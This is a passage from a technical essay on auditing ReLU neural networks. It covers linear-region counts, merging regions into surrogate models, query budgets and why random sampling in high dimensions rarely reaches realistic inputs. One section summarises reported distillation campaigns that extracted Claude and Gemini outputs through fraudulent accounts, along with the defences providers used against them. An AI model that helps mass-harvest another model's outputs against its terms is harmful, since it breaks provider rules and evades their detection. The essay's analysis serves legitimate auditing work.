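On real data, the search took too long to finish. One network predicted Californian house prices from 8 inputs with a single layer of 128 units, and Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions. The hyperplane formula gives 1.5 trillion for this network, so the search had covered about 0.0005 per cent. They also stopped at 8 million for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, even though that search covered only two layers of 64 units. Earlier layers had reduced each photograph to the 10 numbers that those two layers took as input.

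A search that stops early gives a biased sample of regions, because it lists those closest to its starting point first. Gaines and Bi therefore looked up the regions containing 10,000 training points separately. These regions tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so the regions that contain real inputs are not typical of the network's regions overall.

### Counting with a mixed-integer solver

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, describe a whole network in this form. Each hidden unit gets a variable s that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. They split the unit's weighted sum z into a positive part h and a negative part g, so that z = h − g, and require

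h ≤ Hs and g ≤ G(1 − s),

where H and G are the largest values that z and −z can take on the permitted inputs. If s is 0, h has to be zero and the unit outputs nothing. If s is 1, g has to be zero and the unit passes z along. Every combination of zeros and ones that has a solution with all the "on" units strictly positive is a region, and the solver can list them all.

This method counts the regions inside the box of valid inputs, which is usually the number people want. Calculating H and G also identifies units that never switch inside the box and so can't divide it. Serra and Ramalingam obtained exact counts for digit-recognition networks with 22 hidden units in two layers.

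For larger counts, they use a shortcut: they pick a few units at random and require that an odd number of them be on, which removes about half of the patterns. If some pattern usually meets r such requirements, there are probably more than 2^(r−1) patterns. This gives a lower bound that holds with a stated probability, 95 per cent in their experiments. For networks with many regions, it took orders of magnitude less time than exact counting. Requirements that involve only a few units are quick to check but give lower bounds that are too low. In principle, a few hundred requirements would be enough for a count as large as the digit network's, but each check is a search over 512 on/off variables, which can take exponentially long.

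### The regions that data visit

Counting only the regions that contain data takes much less computation than counting them all. This method runs each row of a dataset through the network, records its activation pattern, and counts the different patterns. It needs one evaluation per row and access to the hidden units. Sudjianto and colleagues did this for four datasets, using 80 per cent of each as training data, and wrote out the linear model for every region they found.

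| Dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers | Training rows | Distinct linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave (a wave of changing frequency) | 1 | 4 of 40 units | 1,600 | 64 |
| CoCircles (two noisy concentric circles) | 2 | 4 of 40 units | 1,600 | 530 |
| BostonHouse (house prices) | 13 | 2 of 20 units | about 400 | 155 |
| FicoHeloc (the credit data) | 35 | 4 of 40 units | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

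In the network with one input, 25 training rows share each linear model on average. In the credit network, nearly every row has a linear model to itself. Of that network's listed regions, 98.2 per cent contain either a single row or rows of only one class, so the data inside them cannot show whether their linear models are any good. The list also omits regions that contain no training rows, and the next applicant may well fall into one of those.

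### Merging the credit network's linear models

Sudjianto and colleagues suspected that most of these models were redundant, so they merged them. They grouped models with similar coefficients whose regions had nearby centres, moved groups with too few rows of data (fewer than 30, for example) into larger ones, and fitted a new linear model to the data in each remaining group. They also tried "flattening", in which they built a network with one hidden layer and one unit per merged model, initialized each unit with that model's coefficients, and trained the network a little further.

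The table gives test results averaged over 100 repetitions. For the two regression tasks it shows the mean squared error, where lower is better. For the two classification tasks it shows the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

| Dataset | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Number of merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
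| ChirpWave (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.3 |
| CoCircles (AUC) | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.4 |
| BostonHouse (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 4.0 |
| FicoHeloc (AUC) | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.6 |

On the credit data, one or two linear models predicted as well as the whole network. In the run that Sudjianto and colleagues describe in detail, only one was left, an ordinary logistic regression. Merging worsened predictions more on the wave and the circles, where the relationship between input and output is curved.

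These results measure how well the merged models predict real outcomes, not how closely they reproduce the network's predictions. The merged models were fitted to real outcomes, so they could match the network's AUC and still disagree with it about many individual applicants. AUC also depends only on how cases are ranked, so two models can have the same AUC and give very different probabilities.

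Another of their tests takes the network's linear model from one region and applies it, without refitting, to all the training rows. In a network that predicts mortgage defaults from 55 inputs, with two layers of 5 units and 62 regions containing data, the largest region's model had an AUC of 0.834 on all the rows, compared with 0.848 for the whole network. The models from the next fifteen largest regions had AUCs between 0.761 and 0.832, so these models rank borrowers in much the same way. On the concentric circles, by contrast, the models from the five largest regions had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.50, no better than chance, everywhere else.

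### What changes at a boundary

The matrix formula shows exactly how two neighbouring regions differ. In a network with two hidden layers, the slopes are A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Suppose an input crosses a boundary where one first-layer unit, number i, switches on. One diagonal entry of D₁ changes from 0 to 1, and nothing else changes. Let the row v be the unit's input weights (row i of W₁), let b be its bias, and let the column u be the effect of its output on each of the network's outputs (column i of W₃D₂W₂). Then

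A_new = A_old + uv and c_new = c_old + ub.

The product of a column and a row is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here v. For a unit in a later layer the formulas are the same, except that v and b are the slopes and constant of the unit's z as a function of the original input. Adding the two changes together gives

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + u(vx + b) = f_old(x) + uz(x).

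z is zero on the boundary, so the two formulas agree there and the output doesn't jump. The row v is perpendicular to the boundary, so the slopes along the boundary stay the same and only the slope across it changes. In the digit network, A has 7,840 entries, but the 10 numbers in u and the 784 in v determine how A changes at a boundary.

A rank-one change can still be large. In the seven-region network, the output is x + y on one side of the line x + y = 1. The unit that switches on at that line has z = x + y − 1 and u = −2, so the output on the other side is x + y − 2(x + y − 1) = 2 − x − y, and the slopes in x and y both change from 1 to −1.

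If a surrogate ignores a boundary and keeps using the formula from the previous region, its error is exactly uz(x). At the point (2, 2) in the example, the error is 6. The error is small if the unit has little effect on the output, or if the new region is so thin that z never gets far from zero. Whether either is common in trained networks is an empirical question.

### How much the pieces differ

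Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, compared the number of regions along a path with how much the network's output bends along it, using VGG and ResNet image-recognition networks. They drew a closed path around each of 1,024 training images, through slightly shifted copies of the image. They found every boundary along each straight segment by calculating which unit would switch next. They then measured the area between the network's output along the segment and a straight line joining its values at the two ends. If a segment crosses a hundred regions with nearly identical formulas, this area is close to zero.

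The number of regions on a path was a poor guide to how much the output bent. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 means they rank the paths identically and 0 means they are unrelated. When Gamba and colleagues replaced a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels with wrong ones, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function, the output bent more on every path. The number of regions rose on 95 per cent of the ResNet's paths and on none of the VGG network's.

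They also trained ResNets of increasing width on the noisy labels. The number of regions kept rising with width, but the bending peaked at the width where the network could first fit all its training labels, and then fell. Beyond that point, the regions of wider networks are more alike. All these results were measured along short paths close to training images, so they may not hold elsewhere in the input space.

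Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, clustered the linear functions themselves. They trained four networks on MNIST and calculated the linear function that each network used at each image. Fewer than 1 per cent of images shared a function with another image. For each of the ten outputs, they grouped the functions into clusters and replaced each one with the average of its cluster. These are the percentages of test images that the networks then classified correctly:

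| Clusters per output | One layer of 128 units | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 89.8 |

Inception-v3, a large image-recognition network, goes from chance accuracy with one cluster per output to 96.6 per cent with ten. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the method still uses the original network. To classify a test image, Sattelberg and colleagues run it through the network to get its linear function, then look up the nearest cluster. The choice of cluster can carry a lot of information about the digit, and ten clusters for each of ten outputs allow up to 10¹⁰ combinations. ResNet-152 shows less redundancy even on this generous test, since it loses nine percentage points of accuracy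 with 1,000 clusters per output.

### Region density during training

Recent studies track the number of regions through training and find that it depends heavily on the task and the training method. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on random labels, as Hanin and Rolnick had done, and counted every region in the square from −1 to 1. Each network began with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, networks given 500 points to memorise had 4,229 regions on average, while those given 10,000 points had 41.

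That collapse is a sign that the networks with 10,000 random labels failed to learn. They never formed a useful boundary between the classes, and a function that has learned almost nothing needs few pieces. The optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) also mattered. With 5,000 points, changing it roughly doubled the count after 10,000 passes, from 452 to 962. With three inputs the drop was milder, at least over the 100 passes that Qi and colleagues report. Networks of the same shape fell from about 12,700 regions to 12,209 with 10,000 points and to 6,163 with 100,000.

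A network with fewer regions can also be reasonably accurate. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same architecture in seven ways and counted regions on a plane through three images of different classes. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1 per cent accuracy. A network trained to place images of the same class close together had 41,413 regions and 82.0 per cent accuracy. A network trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had 8,080 regions and 75.7 per cent accuracy. The SimCLR network therefore had almost 90 per cent fewer regions than the ordinary classifier, but its accuracy was less than five percentage points lower.

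Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, study the neighbourhood of a single input. Within the input's own region, the distance to a unit's boundary is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient, so nearby boundaries are easy to identify. If k boundaries in general position cross a small neighbourhood, they divide it into at least k + 1 regions. If each boundary is also flat there, the hyperplane formula gives the maximum. For the credit network, 20 boundaries near an applicant would make between 21 and about a million regions.

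Wei and colleagues say that ordinary training produces far fewer regions near the data than the architecture allows. They add a penalty early in training that pulls region boundaries towards the data. On small artificial datasets, the penalty increased the number of regions and improved performance. On ImageNet, it helped early in training, but final accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

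### Different formulas and different behaviour

In most networks, the number of regions is close to the number of different linear functions, because regions seldom share one. But it can exceed the number of different behaviours by almost any factor, depending on how much error is acceptable.

Suppose a network with one input follows the curve x² between 0 and 1 with 1,000 straight pieces of equal width, each with a different slope. Five straight pieces are enough to stay within 0.01 of the network everywhere on that interval, so at that tolerance the region count is 200 times too high. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 50 pieces are enough, so the count is 20 times too high.

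How much the number of linear models overstates the credit network's useful variety also depends on what the surrogate is for. For predicting outcomes for applicants like those in the data, one or two linear models do as well as 7,423, so the count is several thousand times too high. In the circles network, merging 530 linear models into about nine lowered AUC by 4.5 points. For reproducing a network's own scores, these experiments don't give a factor, because none of them compared the merged models' scores with the network's.

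Nearly all regions contain no data, and there is even less evidence about these. Similarity between regions near the data does not guarantee similarity elsewhere, since crossing a single boundary can reverse every slope. Safely merging a region that contains no data with its neighbour requires knowing how strongly the switching unit affects the output and how large its z becomes inside the region. Both can be calculated from the weights, but someone who can only query the network has to query it inside the region to find out.

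## How many queries can be made

Each query lands in one region, so a query budget of Q can cover at most Q regions. Computing time sets the budget for an auditor who has a copy of the network, while an outsider's budget depends on the price, the provider's rate limits and the terms of use.

### Queries to a copy of the network

A query takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition to the unit's running total, and the network's other operations are few by comparison. The credit network, with 6,401 parameters, needs about 12,800 operations per query. The digit network, with 269,322 parameters, needs about 539,000.

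Assume the auditor's hardware does 10¹⁵ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so

Q = (10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁷) / (2 × number of parameters).

This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁸ queries a year for the credit network and 5.9 × 10¹⁶ for the digit network. The total number of queries grows in proportion to the amount of hardware and the number of years.

The real number of queries would be lower, because the hardware would have to supply the network with data fast enough. At full speed the credit network would process 78 billion inputs a second, and with 35 numbers per input and four bytes per number, that is 11 terabytes of data every second. A year of scores would fill 10 million terabytes, so the auditor's program would have to compare the surrogate with the network as it ran and keep only running totals and the worst disagreements.

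### Queries through a paid interface

An outsider's query budget Q is the smallest of three numbers: the money available divided by the price per query, the rate limit multiplied by the time available, and any cap in the contract.

Suppose a hypothetical provider charges $1 per 1,000 predictions and accepts up to 100 predictions a second. An auditor with $10,000 can buy 10 million queries, which take about 28 hours to run. Querying at the maximum rate for a year would give 3.2 billion queries and cost $3.2 million, so most auditors would run out of money before they ran out of time. At the same price, the 2.5 × 10¹⁸ queries that an auditor could run on a copy of the credit network would cost $2.5 quadrillion.

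A provider may count a request as one query even if it contains many inputs, so query budgets are comparable only if they count inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model GPT-6 Astra made a median of 12 tool calls per audit, but each call could request predictions for an array of patients. Twelve predictions would not have been enough to determine its surrogate models, which had a median of 128 terms.

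The auditor also has to save part of the budget to test the surrogate on new queries, because a surrogate usually matches the network better on the queries used to build it.

### Budgets in studies of surrogates

Researchers who build surrogates typically use thousands to millions of queries. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) grew decision trees much as TREPAN does, querying the original model on n randomly drawn inputs for each split. They set n to 1,000 for a model that predicts diabetes risk from 384 variables, and to 200 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart using four variables. One of their diabetes trees had 31 nodes, 15 of which were splits, so the splits took at least 15,000 queries, and deciding which branch to split next took more.

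They also tested whether a larger budget helped by extracting ten trees from the diabetes model and checking how often two trees had the same split, with the same threshold, in the same place. The share of matching splits rose from 52 per cent with n = 2,000 to 67 per cent with n = 20,000. Even after a tenfold increase in queries, a third of the splits still depended on which inputs the algorithm happened to draw.

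In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) copied classifiers with between 2 and 60 inputs, using up to a million artificial data points. Some of the original classifiers were neural networks with hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units. The copying methods receive only labels, which don't show how close a point is to the boundary between classes, so they estimate each point's distance to the nearest point with the opposite label and train the copy on these distances. With small and medium numbers of points, this generally made the copy more faithful than training on labels alone.

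The distances require extra queries, however. One of the two methods searches around each point separately. With ten rounds of 1,000 probes per point, for example, a million points would need 10 billion queries. The other method shares probes among neighbouring points. If each cluster of 100 points shares 1,000 probes, a million points need 11 million queries, including one for each point. A study that reports "a million points" may therefore have used far more than a million queries.

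Narrower questions need far fewer queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a fairness audit of language models that uses a surrogate to pick informative queries. The audit reached an error of 0.02 with roughly 200 to 350 queries, though the test used only three random seeds. It estimates a single measure of fairness, which takes far less information than copying the model's behaviour on every input.

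### Large-scale querying of language models

AI companies have reported much larger budgets in cases of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models the same month.

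The numbers reported by September were larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 900 a day per account.

An exchange is a prompt and a reply. A language model runs at least once for every token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, so an exchange takes far more computation than a query to a small classifier. The assumed hardware could run 151 million queries on the credit network in about two milliseconds.

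Terms of use can prohibit querying on this scale. Anthropic says the campaigns it described in February broke its terms of service. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say the same of distillation by six Chinese companies.

Providers can also reduce a query budget by detecting and blocking queries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce 151 million exchanges to roughly 1.5 to 15 million.

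The same defences may affect honest auditors. Anthropic lists very high volume and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of distillation, and a systematic audit can have both. A surrogate is also trained on another model's outputs, as a distilled model is. An outside auditor who plans to make many queries should probably get the provider's permission first.

### Dividing the budget by the number of regions

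If a network has R regions, Q queries can visit at most a fraction Q/R of them. The table compares five budgets with three region counts: 1.1 trillion for the credit network's first layer, a rough estimate of 3 × 10³⁵ for the whole credit network, and 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ for the digit network's first layer.

| Budget | Queries | Credit network, first layer | Credit network, all layers | Digit network, first layer |
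|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 31-node tree (Bastani and colleagues) | at least 15,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻³² | 1 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| One query for each of a million points (Jiménez and Pujol) | 10⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁷² |
| $10,000 at the assumed price | 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁷¹ |
| As many queries as the exchanges attributed to Alibaba | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
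| A year on the auditor's own hardware | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ (credit), 5.9 × 10¹⁶ (digit) | all | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

An auditor with a copy of the credit network could visit every first-layer region, since a year's budget allows 2.2 million queries per region. Linear programming can find an input for every first-layer pattern that occurs, without relying on chance, in about 13 days at a million linear programs a second. Tracking the visited regions is also manageable, since one bit per pattern takes 137 gigabytes in total.

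With all layers included, a year of queries would reach at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the estimated total number of regions. A year of queries could reach every region only if the estimate were too high by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

Sampling cannot visit every region of even the digit network's first layer. A million copies of the assumed hardware, running for a million years, would visit at most a fraction 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ of that layer's regions.

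### Repeated visits and unequal regions

Q/R is an upper bound, reached only if every query lands in a new region. If all R regions were equally likely, R random queries would visit only about 63 per cent of them, because many would land in regions already visited. On the same assumption, visiting all 1.1 trillion first-layer regions of the credit network would take about 31 trillion random queries, which the assumed hardware could run in seven minutes. Real regions are not equally likely, though, and it takes 1/p random queries on average to hit a region with probability p. A year of random queries to the credit network would probably miss any particular region with a probability much below 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

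Without the weights, checking a region also takes more queries than visiting it. Confirming that a linear surrogate matches the network's scores throughout a region takes at least one more query than the number of input features, so the minimum is 36 for the credit network and 785 for the digit network. An auditor with the weights needs only one point from the region.

However, these values of R also count regions outside the box of valid inputs, so the same queries could cover a much larger share of the regions that contain valid inputs.

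A tiny ratio doesn't show that a surrogate is wrong, because regions differ in size, in how likely inputs are to fall in them, and in how much a mistake there would matter. The credit network's training rows fall into 7,423 regions, about 2.5 × 10⁻³² of the estimated total. An auditor could visit every region that contains training data with only 7,423 queries. Whether the other regions matter depends on how often new applicants fall into them and on what the network does there.

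The clinical audit shows that a small query budget can be enough to find a common problem. Researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. In some models, the flaw was that the model underestimated risk for a group making up 6 to 13 per cent of the training patients. A random sample of 100 patients has only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 6 per cent of the population. If the flaw affected one patient in a million, the same sample would miss it 99.99 per cent of the time, even if the error was dangerous for that patient.

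## Where sampled inputs fall in high dimensions

An auditor who cannot visit every region usually chooses a sampling distribution, which is a rule for drawing queries at random, such as "give every pixel a random shade of grey" or "pick a past applicant". With two input variables the choice hardly matters, because a few thousand random points from any sensible distribution leave no large gaps. With 35 or 784 variables, a simple rule produces points that are nearly all alike, and they can all be far from the inputs that people care about.

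### Averages of many coordinates

Suppose an auditor queries the digit network with noise images, in which each of the 784 pixels has an independent brightness drawn uniformly between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Each pixel's brightness has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so its standard deviation is 0.29. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total brightness has a variance of 784/12. The mean brightness is the total divided by 784, so its variance is 1/(12 × 784) and its standard deviation is 0.0103. Nearly every noise image therefore has a mean brightness between 0.47 and 0.53, even though individual pixels vary widely.

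Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often such an average can stray. Let X̄ be the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1, and let μ be its expected value. To bound the chance that X̄ is at least t below μ, pick any positive number λ and look at the quantity exp(λn(μ − X̄)), which is at least exp(λnt) whenever that happens. A positive quantity can be a or more times its own average at most 1/a of the time, so

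P(X̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−λnt) × the average of exp(λn(μ − X̄)).

The exponential of a sum is a product, and independence turns the average of the product into a product of n averages. Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most exp(λ²/8) for a quantity confined to an interval of length 1. The whole bound is therefore exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). It is smallest at λ = 4t, where it becomes

P(X̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

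The probability of a given deviation shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates n, so a deviation that is common with two pixels is practically impossible with 784. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

### A noise image as dark as a digit

MNIST images show light handwritten digits on a black background, and their average brightness is about 0.13. A noise image is that dark only if its mean brightness falls 0.37 below its expected value of 0.5. With n = 784 and t = 0.37, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability below 10⁻⁹². The true probability is far smaller, because the inequality also covers pixels that can only be pure black or pure white, which vary more than uniform pixels. A calculation specific to uniform pixels gives less than 10⁻³⁵⁰. A year of queries on the auditor's own hardware (5.9 × 10¹⁶) would almost certainly not include one noise image as dark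 as an average digit, let alone one that looked like a digit.

Darker noise doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel is independently white with probability 0.13 and black otherwise, the mean brightness is right, but both pixels are white in only about 1.7 per cent of neighbouring pairs. In a real digit, most white pixels have white neighbours because they belong to a stroke. The share of white pairs is also an average over hundreds of pixels, so in nearly every noise sample it stays close to 1.7 per cent, which is too low for a real digit.

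### From averages to Lipschitz functions

Concentration also applies to functions much more complicated than an average. A function f is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance s never changes the output by more than Ls. For one output of a ReLU network, L is the length of the steepest gradient in any region that meets the box of valid inputs. As *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) puts it, a Lipschitz function on a high-dimensional sphere or under a Gaussian distribution is effectively constant except on a set of exponentially small probability. If the d coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, then

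P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)).

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. That matters because the input space grows with d, while the range of outputs that random inputs produce does not.

The bound also applies to uniform pixels after a change of variable. A uniform pixel can be written as the standard normal cumulative distribution function applied to a standard Gaussian variable, and the slope of that function is at most 1/√(2π). As a function of the Gaussian variables, f is therefore L/√(2π)-Lipschitz, and the bound becomes 2 exp(−πt²/L²).

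For the digit network, this means that only about 7 noise images in a million get a score more than 2L from the average. Opposite corners of the pixel box are 28 apart, so scores could vary by as much as 28L over the box. The auditor sees only a narrow part of that range. The width of that part depends on L, so a network with very steep slopes can still give noise images a wide range of scores.

The Euclidean bound can fail for yes-or-no inputs, whose coordinates jump between separate values. *On Dimension-dependent concentration for convex Lipschitz functions in product spaces* (2021) describes Talagrand's result that a bound of the same form holds for such inputs if f is also convex, which a network's output usually isn't. McDiarmid's inequality holds for any independent inputs, even if f isn't convex. If changing input i alone can never change f by more than cᵢ, the chance that f differs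 from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + c_d²)).

### Grids, distances and volume

Instead of drawing points at random, the auditor could space them evenly, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions* gives the example of 100 evenly spaced points, which cover a unit interval at a spacing of 0.01. The same spacing in five dimensions takes 10 billion points. A grid with 10 levels for each of the credit network's 35 features has 10³⁵ cells, and a year's budget of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ queries would allow only three levels per feature. For the digit network, a year's budget would cover every black-and-white combination of 55 pixels, with the other 729 held fixed.

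| | 2 inputs | 35 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells at 10 levels per input | 100 | 10³⁵ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| Average distance between two uniform points in the unit box | 0.52 | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| Standard deviation of that distance, relative to the average | 48% | 10% | 2% |
| Share of a ball's volume in the outer 1% of its radius | 2% | 30% | 99.96% |

Like the mean brightness, the squared distance between two points stays close to its average because it is a sum of independent terms, one per coordinate. Two noise images are almost always between 10.7 and 12.2 apart, and each is about 16 from a typical digit. A nearest-neighbour check, which assumes that an untested input behaves like the closest tested one, is not very informative when all the tested inputs are about equally far away.

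The last row comes from a derivation in *Introduction to High Dimensional Data*. Shrinking a d-dimensional shape by a factor of 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, which is at most exp(−εd), so almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its surface. Shrinking the 35-dimensional box of credit features by a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.9³⁵, or 2.5 per cent, of its volume. If an auditor samples applicants uniformly from the box, 97.5 per cent of them will therefore have at least one feature in the top or bottom 5 per cent of its range.

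### Data and random inputs in the same network

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often inputs share a region. If n inputs fall in m regions, their "redundancy ratio" is (n − m)/n, the share of inputs that land in a region already containing an earlier input. The credit network's training rows have a ratio of about 0.06. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio for real images was close to zero in almost every case. On MNIST it was also close to zero before training, so an image having a region to itself does not show that the network has learned to recognise it.

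They then tried random inputs on MNIST networks with a single hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 units, and more than 80 per cent of the inputs fell in a region that an earlier input had already reached. Even the smallest of these networks has 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 1.1 trillion. With a sample of 10,000 inputs, for example, the 40-unit network would show about this repeat rate if 11 of its units were on or off independently, each with probability one half, and the other 29 never changed.

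Concentration and the choice of random inputs each explain much of the result. He and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around the origin, which is the all-black image. (Their appendix describes another kind of random data, with every pixel uniform between 0 and 1.) They considered the scale comparable to that of the digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. But in 784 dimensions, almost every point of the ball is at a distance of about 1 from the origin, while a typical digit is about 9 away. The random inputs were slight variations on one black image, and about half of their pixel values were negative. Among such points, a unit's z has a standard deviation of only 1/28 of the length of its weight vector, so a unit hardly ever switches unless its hyperplane passes within about 0.1 of the origin.

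Uniform pixel noise is much more spread out, so it may well repeat regions less often. The 80 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the digit network either. If just 30 of its 512 hidden units switch freely and independently, even one repeat is unlikely among 10,000 noise images.

The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about uniform sampling. An auditor whose random queries keep landing in regions they have already sampled may conclude that few regions are left to find. That could be true for the chosen kind of noise even if nearly every real image is in a region the auditor has never sampled.

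Regions may also be smaller near the data, which would make them even harder for uniform queries to hit. He et al. measured each region's length along a random direction and found that regions containing digits tended to be shorter than regions containing random inputs. They hypothesize that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. They overstate their evidence when they write that their results "fully support" this, because they compared early and late training only for regions containing digits. They didn't test whether distant regions stay the same.

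### New points and the convex hull

If noise is unrepresentative, the auditor can instead query real inputs and hope that the surrogate also behaves well between them. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which in the plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as predicting outside it. They conclude that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

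Balestriero and colleagues rely partly on a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier ones unless N is at least about 2^(d/2)/d. For 784 dimensions, this minimum is about 10¹¹⁵ points. Real datasets need far more points than the minimum. At d = 20 the minimum is about 51, but when Balestriero and colleagues reduced MNIST to 20 dimensions by random projection, only 12 per cent of test images were inside the convex hull of 50,000 training images.

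They also tested the internal representations of image-recognition networks, along with random projections, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each represented an image by 512 numbers, and they used a random selection of these. Between 81 and 95 per cent of test images were inside the training hull with 10 numbers, depending on the dataset and the representation, but only 0 to 22 per cent were with 30. The credit network has 35 features and about 7,900 training rows, so most new applicants are probably outside its training hull too, unless the features are strongly related.

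New inputs can fall outside the hull of the sampled points even when the data lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than the input space, as real data are usually said to do. Images of a digit, for example, may vary mainly in slant, thickness and a few other respects. Balestriero and colleagues tested such a case in a simulation where the data lie on a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with d, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. On the parabola y = x², for instance, the point (½, ¼) is not on the segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though ½ lies between 0 and 1.

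Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that the hull should be measured along the curve. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the activity of the 128-unit last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve classification accuracy, which shows that they keep what the classifier uses. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that nonlinear compression makes points look more like interpolation than they are, but both findings can be right about their own coordinates.

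Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted correct classification better than hull membership did. Closeness is more useful to an auditor, because being inside the hull guarantees very little about whether a surrogate is right. For example, the six-rule surrogate of the seven-region network is right at all four corners of the square from −2 to 2. The hull of those corners is the whole square, including the triangle where the rules are wrong. If two models agree at a set of points, they are guaranteed to agree throughout the hull only if both are linear across it.

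### Data, perturbed data, generated data and noise

Real inputs are the obvious queries for testing a claim about average agreement on such inputs, but their supply is limited. The credit dataset has fewer than 10,000 rows, while $10,000 buys 10 million queries at the assumed price. Real inputs also leave out cases that have not yet occurred, such as applicants from a new market or applicants who have learned to game the form.

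Adding small random changes to real inputs gives an unlimited supply of test inputs, but these changes rarely move an input far in any one direction. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 784 pixels almost always moves the image a distance of about 2.8, but its movement in any given direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Suppose the network's label changes across a flat boundary at a distance of 1 from the image. Someone who knew the direction could cross the boundary with a step just over 1 long, but random noise would have to move the image ten standard deviations in that direction, which happens about once in 10²³ tries. Testing on randomly perturbed inputs therefore reveals little about how the network handles inputs that someone has altered on purpose.

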